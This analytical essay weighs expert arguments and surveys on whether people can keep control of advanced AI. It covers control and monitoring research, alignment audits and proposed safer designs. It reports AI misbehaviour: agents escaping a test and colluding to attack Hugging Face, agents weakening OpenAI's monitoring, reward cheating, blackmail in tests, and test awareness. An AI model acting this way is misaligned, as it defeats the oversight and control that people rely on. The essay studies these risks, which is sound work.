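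The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current systems learn and could disappear. That is a good answer about learning, but a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need millions of miles of testing before anyone could vouch for it. If learning speeds up and testing doesn't, people will have capable systems for longer before anyone can vouch for them, which should worry Narayanan and Kapoor more than it seems to.

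Narayanan and Kapoor called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, partly because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The reply is that it may be impossible to rank Mozart against Einstein, but anybody can rank Mozart above a tree shrew. This settles whether the idea makes sense, but not whether such a system is coming or how persuasive it would be. In *ai is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong calls the view that control needs no breakthrough "deeply wrong" but thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway.

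### What changed after the incidents

Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 14, 2026). They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. In their 2025 essay, they had written that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is why they were poorly placed to anticipate agents that broke out of a test. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast it could improve at hacking.

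They still think the problem is manageable, and are "cautiously optimistic" that AI control can keep pace. They use "AI control" to mean methods that keep an agent safe even if its aims are bad, including containment and oversight. They agree with security experts that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security practices, and say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They want funding for research on new methods, for turning existing research into usable tools, and for changing companies so that they use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

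This is a retreat from 2025, although a smaller one than it may look, because needing more research is not the same as needing a breakthrough. The earlier essay gave the impression that people would keep control more or less by carrying on as they had with other technologies, whereas in the newer one, control depends on investments that companies had so far failed to make.

Kapoor and Narayanan think an extra dollar does more good in control than in alignment. That seems plausible for now, because OpenAI had monitors it hadn't switched on for the tests. The argument weakens once companies have made the easy improvements. Controls also depend on the system not interfering with them, and in the autumn two cases came to light in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a related complaint about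 the companies' rush to impose restrictions after the summer. She argues that containment requires being able to detect a loss of control, and that this ability has not kept up with what AI can do.

They also object to treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each one. Much of this work would be useful whether the attacker was a person or an AI. But it would protect people only from the dangers identified, and Kapoor and Narayanan's own misjudgement of cyberattacks shows how easily even careful people can get these wrong.

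In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain what such defences would look like. They call the aim resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding certain software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders still came out ahead, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did, though for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may upset the balance again, and want the government to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their weak points before attackers do.

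The essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, but a well-defended hospital is also harder for an uncontrolled AI agent to break into. Resilience reduces the damage from a loss of control but not its likelihood. It complements control well but is a poor substitute for it if the AI system can find new weaknesses faster than hospitals can fix old ones.

### Training systems to behave well

In the November 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over another person. Parents and governments can influence a brain only from outside, yet most people grow up to be reasonably law-abiding. A developer can read and change every weight, and training adjusts all of them towards whatever scores better. Secret plotting by a model would use up capacity that could have raised its score, so training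 should tend to remove it. Belrose and Pope also expected models to learn human values early, because human writing is full of them. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

The prediction about values has held up well. As recently as 2019, Russell, LeCun and Bengio were debating whether AI could ever understand what people value, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Language models then learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text. The claim about plots has held up less well. Training removes whatever lowers the score, but at OpenAI cheating raised the score. Being able to change any weight also helps little if the developer doesn't know which ones to change.

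Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, offered better evidence in early 2026. In 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating more. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he happily reports that the memo "didn't age well".

Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. An AI agent gets a scenario, such as an assistant that helps people shop on the dark web, and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time. The fixes were surprisingly simple. To stop blackmail and similar behaviour,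 Anthropic's researchers made example conversations, practice tasks for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike says that this kind of misbehaviour, which was common in Claude Opus 4, fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

The models may have improved because they had learned to recognise the tests. Leike's team looked inside the network to estimate how much this mattered. They found a training dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested and removed it, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Leike concludes that awareness of tests explains only a small part of the improvement, though he can't say whether this holds for other companies' models.

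This is good evidence that developers can remove a fault they have found and can measure, but the 2026 incidents showed that serious faults can remain. Claude Opus 4.7, which came after the models Leike praised, attacked a company it had recognised as real. Teaching a model not to blackmail a fictional supervisor evidently didn't prevent this. The blackmail result is also less general than the figure suggests, because Anthropic made training data for that specific problem.

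Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, takes a more guarded view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026). He agrees that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but says that the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour falls by 90%, while people give it ten times as many tasks and each failure can do three times as much damage. The expected damage triples, even though the model misbehaves less often per task.

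Barak's best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could have them monitor one another. In the attack on Hugging Face four months later, agents plainly colluded but seldom tried to deceive people, so his claim about scheming has held up better than his claim about collusion. He had warned that both needed constant checking, because it would be hard even to measure the alignment of models that schemed.

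### Leaving the hardest part to AI

Leike says alignment research is still "on easy mode" because researchers can read and understand what today's models produce. With a superhuman model, they would be trying to raise a score they didn't fully trust for work they couldn't understand. He calls this an unsolved problem and admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer.

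His plan is for people to build only an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. They could check its work because it would be roughly at their level and in their field. If people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, this AI could too, and more quickly. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts.

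A commenter on Leike's essay raises the serious difficulty that if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, did most of the research, they could all miss the same thing. Science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different ones and enjoy pointing out each other's. The judgement calls would also be hard to isolate for checking, because even writing code involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot and what looks interesting. Wen and colleagues' nine copies of Claude soon converged on a few ideas when left to choose, which suggests that the worry about shared mistakes is realistic.

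Barak objects for a different reason. He doesn't believe alignment is missing "one clever idea" that an AI could supply. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, and points out that companies will keep giving models riskier work in the meantime.

Researchers well outside Anthropic have also become more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will suddenly overpower everyone else. David Dalrymple, who led the proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

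Transformer reports that Russell also thinks safe, aligned AI is possible. But he thinks companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, similarly thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, thinks well of most current models but worries about future systems that people can't oversee. Posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he might trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recounts a November 2026 disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil over what to infer from the fact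 that current AIs mostly seem nice. An AI's niceness is at least weaker evidence when the people it deals with can switch it off.

### Building a different kind of system

LeCun thinks the trouble lies in language models themselves, because nothing in their design forces them to take into account the consequences of what they produce. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that plans. It would use a learned model of the world to predict the results of a series of actions, calculate how bad those results would be, and adjust the plan until it found the best result it could. Part of the calculation would be fixed by hand, and he would put guardrails there. A kitchen robot holding a knife, for example, could have a rule against swinging its arm when somebody is nearby. Since the system could act only through this planning process, a user couldn't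 get around the rule with clever wording.

An inspector could read the guardrails, which is an advantage over language models. But the design is close to what Russell calls the standard model, and guardrails can leave things out just as objectives can. The design also relies on the system's predictions. Suppose its world model wrongly predicts that one harmful plan in a thousand respects every guardrail. A planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that appear safe, and it will choose one of those if it scores best on the task. A planner that searches better will find more of these errors.

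LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet aircraft. In May 2024 Leike, then leaving OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun answered that this was like demanding in 1925 that somebody make long-haul jets safe. He argued that nobody could have done so before the turbojet existed, and that decades of careful engineering, rather than a magic recipe, later made flying extremely safe.

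The history of jets supports him up to a point. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight within three months in 1954, killing everyone aboard. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked from metal fatigue. By 1958 a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic. Engineers do learn this way, and nobody in 1925 could have predicted that particular fault. But a Comet could not resist being grounded or deceive the people investigating it. Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on whether people will still be able to shut it down.

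LeCun's comparison to 1925 is also out of date. He wrote that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and whether or not they were smarter than a cat, controlling them was already a problem.

Bengio proposes building AI without goals instead of adding guardrails to AI that has them. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI, to answer questions. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use them to estimate how probable an answer is. Developers would train it to explain what people write, whereas they train today's models to imitate and please people. If that worked, the system would know about the human survival instinct without acquiring it.

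It could also serve as a guard for ordinary agents by estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. The estimate would take every plausible theory into account. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 10% probability and implies that the action has a 30% chance of causing harm. The overall risk is 3%, so a guard with a 1% limit would block the action even though the most likely theory implies that it is harmless.

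This design is appealing, and it addresses the argument's second premise more directly than most, because the system has no goals that staying switched on would serve. But it is easy to undo. Somebody could turn the system into an agent with a few lines of scaffolding that repeatedly ask which command is most likely to achieve some aim, run that command and report the result. Customers want agents, so somebody probably would. The guard would also need a very strict limit on the risk of each action, because agents take so many actions that even tiny risks would add up. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match leading models, so for now it is a research programme rather than an alternative a company could adopt.

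### Whether safeguards can keep up

Russell and Hinton claim that nobody can assure control *yet*, so much depends on whether the methods will arrive in time. Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful because of what they call the continuity hypothesis, which holds that AI's abilities and harms grow gradually, so people will see small failures before large ones and can respond to them. They think the 2026 incidents support it. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small.

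That is a fair reading of what happened in public. Inside OpenAI, though, staff missed or misread the early signs, and about eight weeks passed between when they first saw the message board and when they discovered the attack. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by roughly 40% in eight weeks. If AI-run research cut the doubling time to one month, tasks would be about three and a half times as long after the same period. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in automated research in 2025, the AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but argued that a gradual increase could still be dangerous, just as Mount Everest's gradual face would be dangerous to ski down.

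People also hear only about the failures that are discovered. An agent that hid its misbehaviour well would not produce small warnings, and there are signs that hiding may get easier. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. So abilities could grow smoothly while the evidence of misbehaviour disappeared.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the summer's events as the kind of warning that the continuity hypothesis predicts, but drew a more urgent lesson. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared what a swarm like OpenAI's could do if it were more capable and just as badly aligned. Within 6 to 12 months, he thought, such a swarm might be able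 to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He therefore wants to slow down without stopping. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and finally governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models have enough wrong with them to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk".

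In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The complaint is mostly fair. Amodei gives good reasons to think that careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold models back would lower the risk. He says that the right choices can make it "very small", but his reasons don't show how small the risk would be.

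Some of Amodei's own staff are less reassuring. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, particularly when the company making the proposal is winning the race.

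Christiano doubts that companies could slow down safely even if they wanted to. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that time is closer to 10% than to 1%. He would put the takeover risk well above 10% if development went at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence built at full speed would take over. These are one person's guesses, and Erdil gives only a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

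Christiano's reasoning about slowing down doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company that built a very powerful system and then held it back would have something well worth stealing, and he doesn't think companies' security is good enough to protect it. Thieves would have no reason to hold it back. He also doubts that companies would detect problems in time through their risk assessments. Slowing down would therefore be hardest when it mattered most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the remedy as a pause in improving the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment are ready.

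Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Like Leike, he hopes AI systems will find the solution along the way, but he sounds much less comfortable about it.

Barak considers a pause impractical and doesn't trust governments to use the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan further object to strict limits on who may have advanced AI because its basic methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months, whereas nuclear treaties could track enriched uranium. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is willing to hold back further scaling alone if necessary but thinks no company can do enough by itself. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 showed that a leading company can stop some of its work for a couple of weeks. Christiano's proposal could require a much longer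 stop while competitors keep working and thieves keep trying to break in.

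## How much weight the experts' word carries

Russell and Hinton's belief in the argument adds little for a reader who has already examined their reasons, because a weak premise doesn't get stronger when a Nobel laureate accepts it. Their word counts for more if they know something the published arguments leave out, or if the reader can't judge the arguments and has to rely on someone else.

The most eminent experts disagree, so relying on them doesn't settle the matter. Constantin reports that of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun doesn't worry about that "at all". Surveys at least show what less famous researchers think.

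### The 2023 survey

Katja Grace's research group ran the best-known survey in late 2023. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results.

The group randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction. About half were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes both). Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of people put the chance at 10% or more.

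Another version asked about the same outcome, but only where the cause was people's inability to control AI. The median answer, which is the survey's most relevant figure for control, was 10%, higher than the median for the original question. That can't be right, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The wording presumably brought a vivid story to mind. This inconsistency is the survey's clearest sign that these numbers aren't measurements.

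Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question. Grace calls the forecasts rough. They do disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, which she considers their main value.

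### What later surveys found

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them, rather than to estimate probabilities. About 3,700 answered, in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

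These results conflict with the 2023 survey less than they seem to, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents also answered two years before the incidents of 2026, and only about 4% of the people invited gave usable answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. They estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Neither figure is an estimate of loss of control, because AI weapons that obeyed every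 order could also cause a catastrophe on this scale.

Survey answers can depend heavily on how people are asked to express a probability. In 2023 the same institute found that members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X". AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, so the format may affect their answers less. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys also suffer from framing effects, anchoring and selection bias. Selection can make a large difference, as when researchers gave a mean of 16.2% on one question and people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of about 50% on nearly the same question before the event began.

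Opinion on policy is a little clearer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They may still disagree about the size of the risk, since one person might find a 2% risk unacceptable and another might want to stop only at 50%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts do not agree on how likely loss of control is.

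### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that they could switch off if it misbehaved, while others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. So the experts disagree about much the same claims that the argument makes in its second and third premises.

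Overall, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced systems. The two camps overlap. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have thought both, which is a sensible position.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and that the least worried people knew the least about such ideas. He concludes that explaining the ideas better would help. He may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. People can also know a theory well and judge it badly, as astrologers do with astrology. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme,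 so it is weak evidence about safety researchers as a group.

### Hinton's 10% to 20%

Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity is based on his own judgment and that of other experts, not on a model or a count of past cases. In 2024 he said that he would instinctively put the risk above 50%, but gave the lower figure to account for people who disagreed with him. Anyone who adds his estimate to the surveys as further evidence is therefore counting some opinions twice.

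Jensen Huang dismissed all of Hinton's predictions on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in September 2026 and said that this figure was "not grounded on science", according to Constantin. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) adds that Huang called predictions of doom "hurtful", which they could be even if they were true.

Huang is right that the figure isn't scientific. Hinton had more or less said so himself when he told Australian radio that month that people were estimating the risk by instinct (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). But the same objection applies to very low figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and nobody on the list has better data than Hinton. They also aren't all estimating the same thing. Christiano's 46% was his 2023 estimate of the chance that people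 would somehow irreversibly ruin their future within ten years of building powerful AI, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

Hinton's reply, that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, works for a wide range of figures, because nobody would board at 1% either. But people can estimate the risk of a bus crash by counting crashes, and there is nothing comparable to count for superintelligence. A passenger can also take the next bus, whereas going without more advanced AI could mean missing out on new medicines. A closer comparison would be a bus with untested brakes, which a passenger could reasonably refuse to board without any estimate of the chance of a crash.

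Huang seems to accept something like this. He told Klein that AI labs which lack control should not ship their products.

### Hinton's record

The best evidence for Huang's other charge dates from 2016, when Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

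That only partly excuses him, because his advice was about the whole profession, and patients would have suffered if hospitals had followed it. He overlooked the rest of a radiologist's job and how slowly hospitals change. The mistake matters here because the chance of a catastrophe depends on how institutions respond to AI as well as on what AI can do.

He has been much better at judging what neural networks could learn. He worked on them for decades when most AI researchers expected little from them, and in 2012 he and two students built the network that convinced the field. His 2023 warning about manipulation also seems sound, since models later tried blackmail when Anthropic tested them in a fictional company. He told the *Guardian* that rogue agents learning to talk to one another had been dismissed as science fiction, "and it's all happened", which the message board at OpenAI supports.

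So some of his predictions have been right. But a warning that something could happen has no deadline, so events can confirm it but never refute it, unlike his forecast about radiologists, which turned out to be wrong. His successes therefore make his record look somewhat better than it is.

None of this tests the risk estimate of 10% to 20%. Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whether the risk was 15% or 1%, because survival was likely either way.

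### Who gains from alarm and reassurance

Each side accuses the other of having a commercial motive. Hinton said in Las Vegas that companies investing in AI have a "vested interest" in telling people that it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment, Egan reports. This applies to Huang, whose company sells AI chips. Fei-Fei Li, who objected to "fear-mongering", also runs an AI company.

LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism. Russell's research centre at Berkeley did start in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to that movement. LeCun has a commercial interest of his own, since his company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to language models.

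AI companies can also gain from alarm. Telling people that a product is dangerously powerful advertises its power, and any strict rules that follow may be harder on smaller rivals. Anthropic kept issuing warnings around the time of its stock market listing. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) remarks that its new investors can't say Amodei didn't warn them. Hinton told her he was pleased that the company gives such warnings. The warnings may be sincere, but they also protect the company legally if things go wrong.

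Hinton has less to gain than most, since he has retired, though critics can answer that retired academics no longer know the latest systems from the inside. Many people who do know them say much the same. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. In September a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The employees' statement shows that the worry isn't confined to people who have left the field, but it doesn't show what most employees think, since those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

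### What different experts know

People who build AI learn what models can do and how little anyone can explain about them, but that work doesn't train them to forecast world events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at forecasting such events, have done worse than AI experts on AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so both estimates were far too low, though the experts' was closer.

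Forecasters do better on questions similar to ones they have seen before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, largely junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts of 2025 scores on AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that AI as capable as people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their success with benchmarks is weak evidence for that estimate, because benchmark scores arrive within months and let forecasters learn from their mistakes, while forecasts of human extinction get no such feedback. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who also lack such feedback, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five points to AI.

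Safety engineers have a third kind of expertise, in what evidence it takes to show that a failure is rare. Most AI researchers have never had to produce such evidence. How much risk is worth taking is a separate question. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this issue, supported the survey. These experts know about weighing dangers against strategic advantage, but they have no special knowledge of how likely AI is to fail.

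AI researchers are well placed to judge whether an accepted method exists for assuring control of highly capable systems, so their word that none does deserves a lot of weight. One working method would prove them wrong, and any company that had one would have good reason to show it to regulators and customers. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and METR found Anthropic's evidence insufficient. LeCun doesn't claim to have a finished method either, and expects engineers to develop one along with the technology. People who disagree about much else, including some whose companies would profit if such a method existed, therefore agree that there isn't one yet.

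The experts have no comparable knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and expert estimates change with the wording of the question. Hinton told Australian radio that the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%. LeCun would reject even the lower limit, and no survey can show which of them is right.
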